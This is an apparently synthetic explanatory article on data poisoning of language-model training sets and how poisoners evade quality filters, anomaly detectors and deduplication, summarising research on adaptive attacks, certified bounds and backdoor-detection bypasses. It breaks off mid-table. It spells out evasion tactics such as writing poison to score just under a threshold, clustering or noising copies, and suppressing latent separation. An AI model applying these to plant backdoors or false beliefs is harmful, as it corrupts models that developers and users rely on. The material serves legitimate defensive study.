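# Training-data filters as targets: how poisoners adapt to known filters, and what secrecy, ensembles and randomness change

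## How training data is filtered and how it is poisoned

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the public web. Much of the web is menus, spam, advertising and repeated boilerplate, and models that learn from such text perform worse, so developers filter the copied text before training on it. A filter here means any automatic rule or classifier that decides which items enter a training set.

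Data poisoning means placing items in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006. That attack targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. A poisoner, the person or group placing the items, gains nothing from text that the filters remove, and therefore has a reason to study the filters and write text that passes them. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attack" for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

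### A web page on its way into a training set

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies an article about bicycle brakes from a hobbyist's website. Many developers get such copies from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. The archive offers each page both as a raw file, with all its layout code, and as plain text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that the plain text kept too many menus, so they extracted the article text from the raw files instead, and models trained on the result did better. Any text the extraction tool drops never reaches later filters or the model.

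The Olmo team at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) how many documents remained after each of the later filtering stages, starting from 252.6 billion. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Simple rules then removed pages that were too short or too long, or that contained too many symbols, repeated text or common spam phrases. Next, the team used a small classifier to predict each page's language and kept only English text. Further rules on individual sentences left 38.8 billion documents, 84.6% fewer than at the start.

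The language check alone can remove more than half of a crawl. In Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb data set, a page passes this check if the classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65. About 40% of the extracted documents pass, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

The rules used to filter text for quality are crude. Penedo and colleagues collected more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse sample of web text. Where the worse sample had noticeably more pages in some range of values, they set a threshold and treated pages beyond it as suspect. They tested the resulting 16 candidate rules by training small models with and without each one, and kept three, which someone who can't read English could apply. These rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end with a punctuation mark, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at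 least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised the average benchmark score by about one percent.

The next step is to remove duplicates. The Olmo team removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, then long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion. The usual way to find near-copies is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers computed from its word sequences, so that similar documents tend to get matching numbers. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 numbers per document from its five-word sequences, split them into 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of all the five-word sequences that occur in either,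 the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. Deduplication therefore reduces a page pasted onto a hundred sites to roughly one copy but keeps most of a hundred thorough rewordings of it.

The last step in this pipeline is a learned quality classifier. The Olmo team followed a design from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which compared several ways of scoring pages and got the best models from one of the simplest, a fast classifier that works on words and word pairs. Its good examples were instructions with model answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms. Its bad examples were random web pages. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores, because models trained on the top 15% or 20% did worse. The classifier measures how closely a page resembles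 a helpful explanation, so a clear but false explanation may score just as high as a true one.

The Olmo team used the scores to decide both which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. It sorted pages into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each, discarded the lowest bands and repeated the highest up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. Repetition matters to a poisoner as much as the odds of passing the filter, because a poison page that scores near the top of its topic could enter training several times.

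Other developers run the same stages in a different order, and some add stages of their own.

### What different filters look for

Nearly all the filters in that pipeline are quality filters, which look for badly written, garbled or worthless pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, identify the underlying assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. This is reasonable for ordinary web junk because its makers seldom bother to write well, but that reason doesn't apply to text from someone who wants it in the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that these filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections".

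Content filters remove documents on unwanted subjects, regardless of their quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built one to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. They had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 papers and other documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless, since a public-health notice may also mention pathogens. A second-stage classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, could then clear the harmless ones. In their strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged. They designed the filter to protect against someone who later tampers with the finished model to extract dangerous knowledge, and it would not catch poisoned documents about unrelated subjects such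 as car brands.

Anomaly detectors look for items that differ from the rest, and they are the only one of these three kinds of filter designed with poisoners in mind. Removing suspicious-looking items before training is called data sanitisation. NIST's rationale for it is that poison typically looks different from data that no attacker controls. In the earliest such procedure for unlabelled data, Cretu and colleagues trained many models on separate slices of network traffic and used the models' votes to identify abnormal packets. Nelson and colleagues, working on spam, left out any item that made the classifier less accurate when added to the training data. Later methods search for statistical outliers or unusual clusters. All these methods assume that poison differs from normal data, and an adaptive attack targets that assumption. A poisoner who knows what the detector counts as normal can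 try to write poison that fits that definition.

Duplicate removal compares items with each other, which fits none of these descriptions. It hinders poisoners only by accident, when they insert the same text too many times.

### What poisoners want

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies training items and the victim does the training. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Data filters apply only to data poisoning. Data poisoners have several aims, which differ in how much poison they require and how easily anyone would notice the attack.

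One aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. NIST classes this as an availability attack and notes that developers can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary performance measures. Zhang and colleagues studied an example from outside the laboratory, Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poison that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so ordinary tests can miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison a backdoor takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and mixed in 100, 250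 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The researchers put the poison straight into the training set, so 250 is the number of documents that would have to get past any filter. The figure also comes from one rather simple kind of backdoor, in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

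Planted beliefs need no trigger, because the poisoner wants the model to repeat a claim or favour a product whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rival companies. When one token in a thousand came from poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the poisoner's company in 71.5% of test cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, then cut the gap to under three percentage points. Smaller models kept more of the effect. This evidence suggests that a planted preference is harder to make last than the first result implies, though the remaining gap might be enough for a poisoner who only needs to tip close comparisons.

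The poison has to go unnoticed for all these aims. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" to mean several things, and they propose distinguishing the stealth of the poisoned items from that of the poisoned model. Only the stealth of the items matters for passing a filter. A poisoned page can look ordinary and still produce a model whose odd behaviour reveals the poisoning.

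### Thresholds and errors

Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose an anomaly detector gives each page a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and removes every page that scores above the threshold. Its developer tests two thresholds on a set of 990 genuine pages and 10 poisoned ones.

| Threshold | Genuine pages removed (false positives) | Poison pages kept (false negatives) | Survival rate of poison |
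|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 of 990 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99 of 990 | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold raises the number of poisoned pages caught from four to eight, but it also removes 94 more genuine pages. At the stricter setting, 99 of the 107 removed pages are genuine, and that share would be higher in a real crawl, where poison is far rarer than one page in a hundred. A developer that lost a tenth of the 9.7 billion documents the Olmo team had after removing duplicates would lose 970 million pages.

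The lower the survival rate, the more documents a poisoner must place on the web. Getting 250 into the training set takes 1,250 if one in five survives, and 25,000 if one in a hundred does. But the survival rates in the table describe only the ten poison pages that the developer had. A poisoner who knows that the threshold is 0.5 and can compute the score can rewrite each page until it scores 0.49. All ten then survive, and the filter still removes the 99 genuine pages.

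Developers rarely consider poisoning when they set filter thresholds. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the scores. They kept pages that scored 3 or more because that threshold gave the best balance of benchmark results. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much because they worried more about missing a single document on a dangerous subject. A developer who wants to keep as much good text as possible cannot filter every subject that strictly.

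### What an attacker knows and can do

Slipping an item past a filter requires some knowledge of that filter, and the knowledge comes in separate pieces:

- its design, for example that a pipeline checks punctuation first and then scores each page with a classifier trained on explanations;
- its parameters, meaning the exact thresholds and the weights that the classifier has learned;
- its training data, the good and bad examples behind those weights;
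- its decisions, meaning which items it accepts. An attacker with query access can submit items and see the answer. A published data set gives similar information late, since anyone can search it for their own page.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, except perhaps its answers to queries. NIST treats the white-box case as a worst-case test, but it is close to the ordinary case for several open pipelines, because their developers publish the code and often the classifiers too. Penedo and colleagues released their processing code and observed that other developers treat their curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets.

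Gray-box attackers fall between these extremes. They often test their attacks on a surrogate, a stand-in for a filter or model they can't access. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu and colleagues (2018) described such attackers by what they know about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and by how many of the features they can alter. They reported success on the surrogate separately from success on the victim, since an attack that works on one may fail on the other. In their experiments on evading classifiers, attacks carried over to the victim much less well when the attacker could not change some of the features, though above a certain level of control this restriction made no difference.

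Graf and colleagues assume this intermediate kind of attacker, who has no access to the developer's pipeline, data or model but can run any published filtering tool. The assumption is modest, since anyone with a computer fits it.

Poisoners usually add items, either by putting up their own pages or by posting comments on other people's. Editing existing items is harder but sometimes possible. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that about $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of either of two large image data sets, whose lists still pointed to those domains. Fendley and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion. A poisoner who can only add items cannot remove the honest pages that contradict the planted claim or control how the developer trains the model.

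## The filter as a constraint on the attacker

Poison can pass a filter by design, by luck, or because poisoners submitted many kinds and only the better ones got through. The finished training set looks the same in each case, but replacing the filter is less likely to help against a poisoner who studied the current one, since that poisoner will probably study the replacement too.

### What makes an attack adaptive

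The standard definition of an adaptive attack comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model misjudge them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Only the threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker knows and can do, restricts the attack. If the developer then changes the defence, an adaptive attack has to take the change into account.

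Researchers insist on adaptive attacks because, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one even if it is weak. A new defence must withstand the existing attacks, but that is not enough to show that it is strong. Adaptive attacks are also hard to carry out well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all 13. Adaptive attacks also defeated many defences against poisoned images soon after their publication, according to *ECLIPSE* (2024).

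An attack can also pass a filter that it wasn't designed to evade. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers trained a small language model, Llama-7B, on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poison consisting of refusals to answer. They then tried a filter from earlier work that removes the examples with the highest loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit an example. Removing half of the examples eliminated only 48% of the poison, about what random removal would achieve. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to refuse during its earlier training, so refusals fitted its predictions well. If they are right, the same filter might work on a model that had never learned to refuse.

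Some attackers try to make their poisoned data look normal without knowing which defence they face. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) call such attacks stealthy and distinguish them from adaptive ones.

### Survivorship

A filter can make poisoners seem to have adapted when they haven't. Suppose they submit 100 poisoned pages, 90 crude and 10 careful.

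| Kind of page | Submitted | Survival rate | Average number surviving | Share of surviving poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Careful | 10 | 90% | 9 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 13.5% | 13.5 | 100% |

Careful pages made up a tenth of the poison submitted but two thirds of what got through the filter. A developer who studied only the surviving poison would wrongly conclude that most poisoners are skilled. The removed pages are just as misleading in the other direction, because about 99% of them are crude.

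The filter multiplies the ratio of careful to crude pages by the ratio of their survival rates. Here that is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which turns a ratio of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. If a second filter had the same survival rates and judged pages independently of the first, it would multiply the ratio by 18 again. Careful pages would then make up 97% of the surviving poison, even though no poisoner had changed anything.

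Poisoners who can see which pages passed the filter can write more like them. If their next 100 pages copy the mix of the survivors, with 67 careful and 33 crude, about 62 pages survive instead of 13 or 14. Copying the survivors once more raises the figure to about 88. Poisoners can adapt this way without knowing what the filter measures, because a published data set reveals its decisions.

A developer can check whether poisoners are adapting by keeping a fixed collection of old poison and running every new version of the filter on it. If the filter still catches the old collection but misses a growing share of newly submitted poison, the poisoners have probably changed their methods. A fair sample of new poison is hard to get, however, because the developer knows only about pages that someone has recognised as poison.

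### The attacker's problem

In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2021; first version circulated in 2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang worked out what a fully informed poisoner would do. They studied small classifiers rather than language models, and their attacker wants to make the classifier worse at everything.

Take a developer who wants a program that separates spam from genuine email. Each training item is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* lists how often each word occurs in an email and *y* is its label. The developer starts with a clean set *D*c. The attacker adds a set of poisoned items *D*p, whose size is a fraction ε of the clean set. The developer receives the two sets mixed together and sanitises them in four steps:

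1. Compute a summary β of the mixed data, such as the average email in each class.
2. Give every item a score *s*(*x*, *y*), based on β, that says how anomalous the item is.
3. Set a threshold τ for each class so that a chosen percentage of its items score above it.
4. Discard those items and train on the rest.

The feasible set *F* contains all the items that would score below the threshold, including emails that nobody has written yet. The attacker's problem is then:

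maximise *L*(θ; *D*test) by choosing *D*p,
subject to |*D*p| = ε|*D*c| and *D*p ⊆ *F*,
where θ minimises *L*(θ; *D*c ∪ *D*p).

*L* is the average loss and θ denotes the model's parameters. The attacker looks for a fixed number of poison items that all pass the filter and make the trained model do worst on the test emails. The filter enters the problem only through the condition *D*p ⊆ *F*. A stricter filter shrinks *F* and may rule out the most harmful items, but the attacker can still choose the worst of those that remain. How much harm they can do depends on the data and the filter.

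The problem is hard to solve because the attacker can't work out how much damage a set of poisoned items would do without knowing which model the developer would train on it. Koh and colleagues simplified the problem in several ways. They replaced the test error, the share of test items that the model gets wrong, with a smooth loss that is easier to optimise. They also assumed that the filter removes no clean items. This assumption favours the defender, because an attacker might trick the filter into discarding the most useful clean data.

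They also computed the feasible set from the clean data alone, as if poison could not change which points the filter accepts. For filters based on class averages, this is nearly true. If two classes are equal in size and the poison equals 3% of the clean data, poison placed entirely in one class makes up less than 6% of that class. If every poisoned item stays within the allowed distance of the clean average, the average moves by less than 6% of that distance.

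### Five sanitisation defences

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that cover the common approaches to finding anomalies, each of which computes a different score. In the formulas below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, μ*y* is the average of the item's own class, and ‖·‖ means length.

| Defence | Score of an item (*x*, *y*) | Items it removes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | ‖*x* − μ*y*‖ | Those far from their class average |
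| Slab | \|(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(*x* − μ*y*)\| | Those far from their class average along the line joining the two averages |
| Loss | ℓ(θ*D*; *x*, *y*), the loss under a model trained on all the data | Those that this model fits badly |
| SVD | ‖(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*x*‖, where the columns of *V* are the main directions of variation in the data | Those that the main directions describe badly |
| k-NN | Distance from the item to its *k*-th nearest neighbour | Those with few similar items around them |

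The L2 defence treats all words alike, so it may remove an email full of rare gardening terms for being far from the average genuine email, even if those terms have no bearing on whether it is spam. The slab defence ignores such differences because it considers only the direction in which the average spam email differs from the average genuine one. It keeps the emails that lie between two parallel planes, which is where its name comes from. For simple classifiers, the loss defence also uses one direction, but it learns that direction by training a model.

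Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way of finding a few combinations of words that account for most of the variation between emails. The SVD defence assumes that clean emails are close to some mixture of these combinations and that poisoned emails are not. The *k* nearest neighbours (k-NN) defence makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. Koh and colleagues set *k* to 5, so an email passes if at least five others are close enough to it.

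### Poison that vouches for itself

An attacker can exploit the k-NN defence by submitting six copies of the same strange email. Each copy then has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score. Three per cent of the spam data set that Koh and colleagues used is about 124 emails, far more than the six needed.

Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss defences. A tight group of poisoned items can become one of the main directions of variation, so the SVD defence no longer flags it as unusual. Fitting one odd item reduces a model's total training loss very little, but fitting one item in a cluster means fitting them all, so training is more likely to accommodate them and their loss falls. These three defences rely on anomalies arising independently, as random errors do, but a poisoner can coordinate them.

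Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken the attack on two common kinds of classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression, even though the poisoner gives up the freedom to place each item where it does most harm. If the filter's feasible set is convex, meaning that any item lying between two allowed items is also allowed, then copies of just two distinct items, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof works because training depends on the combined pull of the poisoned items on the model's parameters, which copies of one well-chosen item in each class can match.

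A developer could respond by deleting exact duplicates. The attacker can then add a little random noise to each copy, so that the copies are no longer identical but remain close together.

Clustering does little against the L2 and slab defences, because a few items can barely move a class average. The attacker instead builds the filter's formula into the optimisation as a constraint. For the L2 defence, this means searching only among items that satisfy ‖*x* − μ*y*‖ < τ. Word counts in an email must be whole numbers, and rounding them can push an item back over the threshold, so Koh and colleagues set the constraint to allow for rounding.

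### Three attacks

Koh and colleagues developed three ways of finding approximate solutions to the attacker's problem. All of them use both clustering and constraints.

The influence attack improves the poison in small steps. At each step, it estimates how a slight change to a poisoned item would alter the trained model and, through the model, the test loss. It then moves the item in the direction that raises the loss. If the item leaves the feasible set, the attack moves it to the nearest point inside. Using an estimate avoids retraining the model after every change but still takes a lot of computation, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

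The KKT attack works backwards from the result. The attacker first looks for "decoy parameters", a flawed model that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The second property matters because a few poisoned items could not drag training towards a model that most of the data contradicts. The attacker then looks for poison inside the feasible set that would make training end at that model. Training ends where the pulls of all the items cancel out:

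Σ ∇ℓ(θdecoy; clean items) + Σ ∇ℓ(θdecoy; poisoned items) = 0

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises an item's loss fastest. Once the attacker has chosen the decoy, the first sum is known and only the poisoned items remain to be found, which is much easier than solving the original problem. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a general form of this kind of equation. Decoy parameters also help the attacker evade the loss defence, whose scores depend on a model that is trained only after the poison has been made. The attacker can require every poisoned item to have a low loss under the decoy, since that is roughly the model the developer will end up with.

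The min-max attack, which builds on earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues, replaces the test loss with the loss on the combined training data. The attacker then maximises the same loss that training minimises, a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The attack repeatedly picks the feasible item with the highest loss under the current model, then updates the model. The original version tended to pick items that no model could fit, and the loss defence removed them. Koh and colleagues therefore required each item to have a low loss under the decoy parameters.

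The attack experiments used Enron emails, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed 5% of each class, more items in total than the attacker had added. For each attack, the error given below is the one under the most effective of the five defences.

| Attack | Test error on Enron emails | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 3% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes to reach 17% error |
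| KKT | 22.6% | 27 seconds to reach 17% error |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes to reach 23% error |

The same proportion of poison raised the error from 12% to 29% on a larger set of IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative. The influence attack was too slow to run on that data.

Earlier attacks that ignored the defences all failed against them, and partial adaptation wasn't enough either. A simpler influence attack, which satisfied the L2 and slab constraints but did not cluster its items, could not push the error above 11% under the loss and SVD defences. The min-max attack without decoy parameters raised the error to only 10% under the loss defence. The damage in the table therefore depended on designing the poison around all the defences, and a developer who had tested the defences only on older attacks would have thought them sound.

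### How far the result reaches

The white-box attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and the possible defences. When Koh and colleagues withheld some of this information, the attacks weakened but usually still worked. The numbers overestimate what an ordinary poisoner could do.

The classifiers were also linear, meaning they add up weighted word counts and compare the total with a cut-off. The theorem about two distinct items and the speed of the KKT attack both depend on this form.

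The attacks did much less damage on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens that a linear classifier tells apart with an error of only 0.7%. Even with ten times as much poison, equal to 30% of the clean data, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. When the attacker recomputed the feasible set as the poison shifted it, the increase was 7.5 points. But Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier raised the error by 39 points with the same amount of poison, using a specialised method that moved the class averages until the slab defence became useless. The weak result at 30% is therefore due at least as much to the attack as to the data. With small amounts of poison, which hardly move the averages, MNIST-1-7 does seem hard to damage.

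### The same problem in neural networks

The attacker's problem is far harder when the victim is a deep neural network, because solving it directly would mean working out how each change to the poison affects every step of a long training run. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) avoided this calculation in *Witches' Brew*. To make a network misclassify one particular image, they altered other training images so that these would pull the network's parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of that image would. They succeeded against networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by altering 0.1% of the images. The constraint was a limit on how much each pixel could change, so that a person checking the images would see nothing wrong. This limit also defines a feasible set, but it models a human inspector rather than any particular automatic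 filter.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replaced the strict constraint with a trade-off. Their attacker maximises α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection, where α runs from 0 for pure stealth to 1 for pure damage. They studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, and tested both linear models and neural networks. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Stealthier poison did less damage to an unprotected model. At α = 0.1, however, most of the defences made the predictions worse than having no defence. One of them, TRIM, keeps the items that a model fits best. When poison lies close to the genuine data, TRIM may discard unusual genuine items and keep the poison. An attacker can therefore beat an unknown filter if it uses a common test for suspicious data. Some of these experiments used much larger shares of poison than the 3% in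 the Enron test. The researchers think such shares are realistic for networks of cheap sensors, but they would be hard to achieve on the open web.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison for language models that survived all 11 data-level defences tried. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evading a filter limits the attacker, using models that learn from images paired with text. It argues that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned items push it in a consistent direction, and that this tends to leave traces, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures. Its filter ranks items by six such traces and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean items.

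In the next tests, attackers had complete knowledge of the filter. When one backdoor attack, BadCLIP++, varied only the wording, the filter still caught all the poison. Changing both images and wording let 99% of the poison through, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. Another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, kept more of its strength. With two alternative phrasings, about 87% of its poison survived, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. That is roughly half the original version's success rate of about 31% in a separate run with no filter.

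The burden of evading the same filter thus varied widely between two attacks. These figures may also overstate it, because the filter's designers carried out the adaptive attacks themselves and tried only a few kinds of change. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences and found that the designers' own adaptive tests had missed successful attacks on every one.

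## How much harm fits inside a known filter

A filter that poison can pass is still useful if whatever passes does little harm. When attackers want to make a model less accurate overall, researchers can sometimes calculate the most damage the attackers could do despite the filter. Backdoors are harder to limit this way because they need so few poisoned items.

### Three poisoned points

In a simple example, 100 genuine points lie on a line, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A poisoner who adds three points at 100 moves the average to 300 / 103, or about 2.9. If a filter removes every point more than 2.9 away from 0, the poisoner can move the average most by putting all three points at 2.9, which shifts it by 8.7 / 103, or about 0.08. If the genuine points follow a bell curve, the filter removes fewer than one in 200 of them.

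The smaller shift does far less harm to a classifier. Suppose a second class has an average of 6 and the same spread, and the classifier puts its dividing line halfway between the two averages, at 3. The classifier then misclassifies about 0.13% of the second class. Unfiltered poison moves the line to about 4.5 and raises that error to about 6%. Poison that stays inside the filter raises the error to less than 0.16%.

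This protection weakens when items have many features. If each point has 10,000 independent coordinates instead of one, the small deviations add up, and genuine points typically lie √10,000 = 100 away from their average. A filter that keeps them has to allow a distance of about 100. Three poisoned points at that distance, all in the same direction, move the average by 2.9 again. Hardly any genuine point lies more than 3 from the average in that direction, but a filter that measures only total distance cannot tell the poisoned points from the genuine ones.

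### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to calculate an upper bound on the average test loss of real classifiers trained on poisoned data. The bound covers every attack that uses a given amount of poison, including attacks nobody has tried. They assumed that the attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training method.

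Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the data that pass the filter, so no other model has a lower total. Choose any model θ, for instance one trained on clean data alone. Whatever the attacker does, the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of θ. The loss of θ on each poisoned item, in turn, can't exceed its loss on the worst item in the feasible set *F*. With *n* clean items and ε*n* poisoned ones, this gives:

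average loss ≤ (1/*n*) *L*(θ; *D*c) + ε × max ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*), with the maximum taken over all items (*x*, *y*) in *F*

Here *L* adds up the losses on the clean items. Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.04 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. Poison equal to 30% of the clean data can't push the average loss above 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. If an item that passes the filter has a loss of 10, the limit is 3.04, which is too high to be useful. The classifiers in this study used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified item, so an average loss of 0.10 means an error rate of at most 10%.

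The search for the lowest limit also produces an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is close to the true worst case. Koh and colleagues later developed the attack into their min-max attack.

The limit is approximate. It assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data, which is reasonable for a large data set and a model that can't memorise it. It also assumes that the filter doesn't discard clean items the model needs, and that the loss is convex, which ensures that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so an attacker might steer its training towards a bad solution that the calculation doesn't cover.

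### Why the images held up and the text did not

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the L2 and slab filters, which both measure how far an item is from its class average. They gave the combined filter the true class averages, which no real developer knows, to see how well such a filter could work at best.

Two image data sets, MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish), held up well. Even when poison equalled 30% of the clean data, no attack the researchers tried raised the test error above 4% on either. The researchers calculated limits of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. On the IMDB film reviews, by contrast, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The Enron emails were also much easier to attack than the images, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* later confirmed.

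The average 1 and the average 7 are far apart compared with the distances that the filter allows. A poisoned item therefore has to resemble the class on its label, and a good model fits it fairly easily. The average positive review and the average negative review are much closer together. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film. These words push genuine reviews far from their average, as the extra coordinates did in the example above. The filter has to allow for that distance, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to mislead the classifier.

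The calculated limits are of little use for judging how vulnerable the text data was, because they were far above the damage of any attack the researchers found. The researchers had allowed fractional word counts to make the calculation manageable. The evidence that the text was vulnerable comes from the successful attacks, which were on filters that count words. Steinhardt and colleagues suggested that a filter based on a language model might restrict attackers more.

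### When poison moves the filter

In practice, developers have to estimate class averages from data that may already contain poison. In the example with points on a line, suppose the filter still allows a distance of 2.9, but measured from the average of everything received. The poison pulls that average towards itself, so it can be placed farther out and still pass. With three poisoned points, the average moves by 0.087, compared with 0.084 when the filter measures from the clean average. With 30, it moves by 0.87 instead of 0.67, and the poison sits at 3.77.

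Filters that depend on a direction, such as slab, can fail more suddenly. Steinhardt and colleagues were able to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 points with 30% poison because the filter was fitted on the poisoned data. They put almost all the poison in one place, which moved one class average and rotated the line between the two class averages. The filter then measured in the wrong direction and accepted items far outside the original feasible set. On Dogfish, the same amount of poison raised the error from 1% to 22%.

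The researchers could still show that both image data sets were safe with 5% poison or less. Few poisoners could supply 30% of a web crawl, but they might reach that share on a narrow subject. If a topic has only 1,000 genuine pages, someone who writes 300 more has reached it for any filter fitted on that topic alone.

### Backdoors and average loss

A backdoored model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, so its average loss hardly changes. That loss can stay well below Steinhardt and colleagues' limit even if the model responds to the trigger every time. An attacker can also need very few items, as with the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

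Newer guarantees do cover backdoors, but they come from the training method instead of a filter. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train classifiers on random samples of the data with random noise added, then average the predictions. They can prove that a given prediction would not change if an attacker altered up to a certain number of training items and slightly changed the test input. The proof assumes that the attacker replaces training items without adding new ones, whereas poisoners on the open web mostly add them.

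### Looking for poison inside the network

Without guarantees, researchers looked for traces that backdoors leave in neural networks. Before making a prediction, a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation. Inputs that share important features tend to have similar lists. Suppose a poisoner adds a trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". The pictures still look like dogs, so the network has to learn a signal for the trigger that outweighs everything else in the image. That signal tends to separate the poisoned pictures from the genuine cat pictures.

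Several filters rely on this separation. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and compares its representations of items with the same label. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which these representations vary most and removes the items farthest along it. Activation Clustering divides the representations into two groups and checks whether one is poisoned.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker can suppress the separation. They trained an image classifier together with a second network that predicted from each representation whether the image contained the trigger, and they penalised the classifier whenever that prediction was correct. The table gives their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each case they filtered the data, trained a new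 model on what remained and measured how often the trigger worked.

| Filter | Attack success, ordinary backdoor | Attack success, adaptive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
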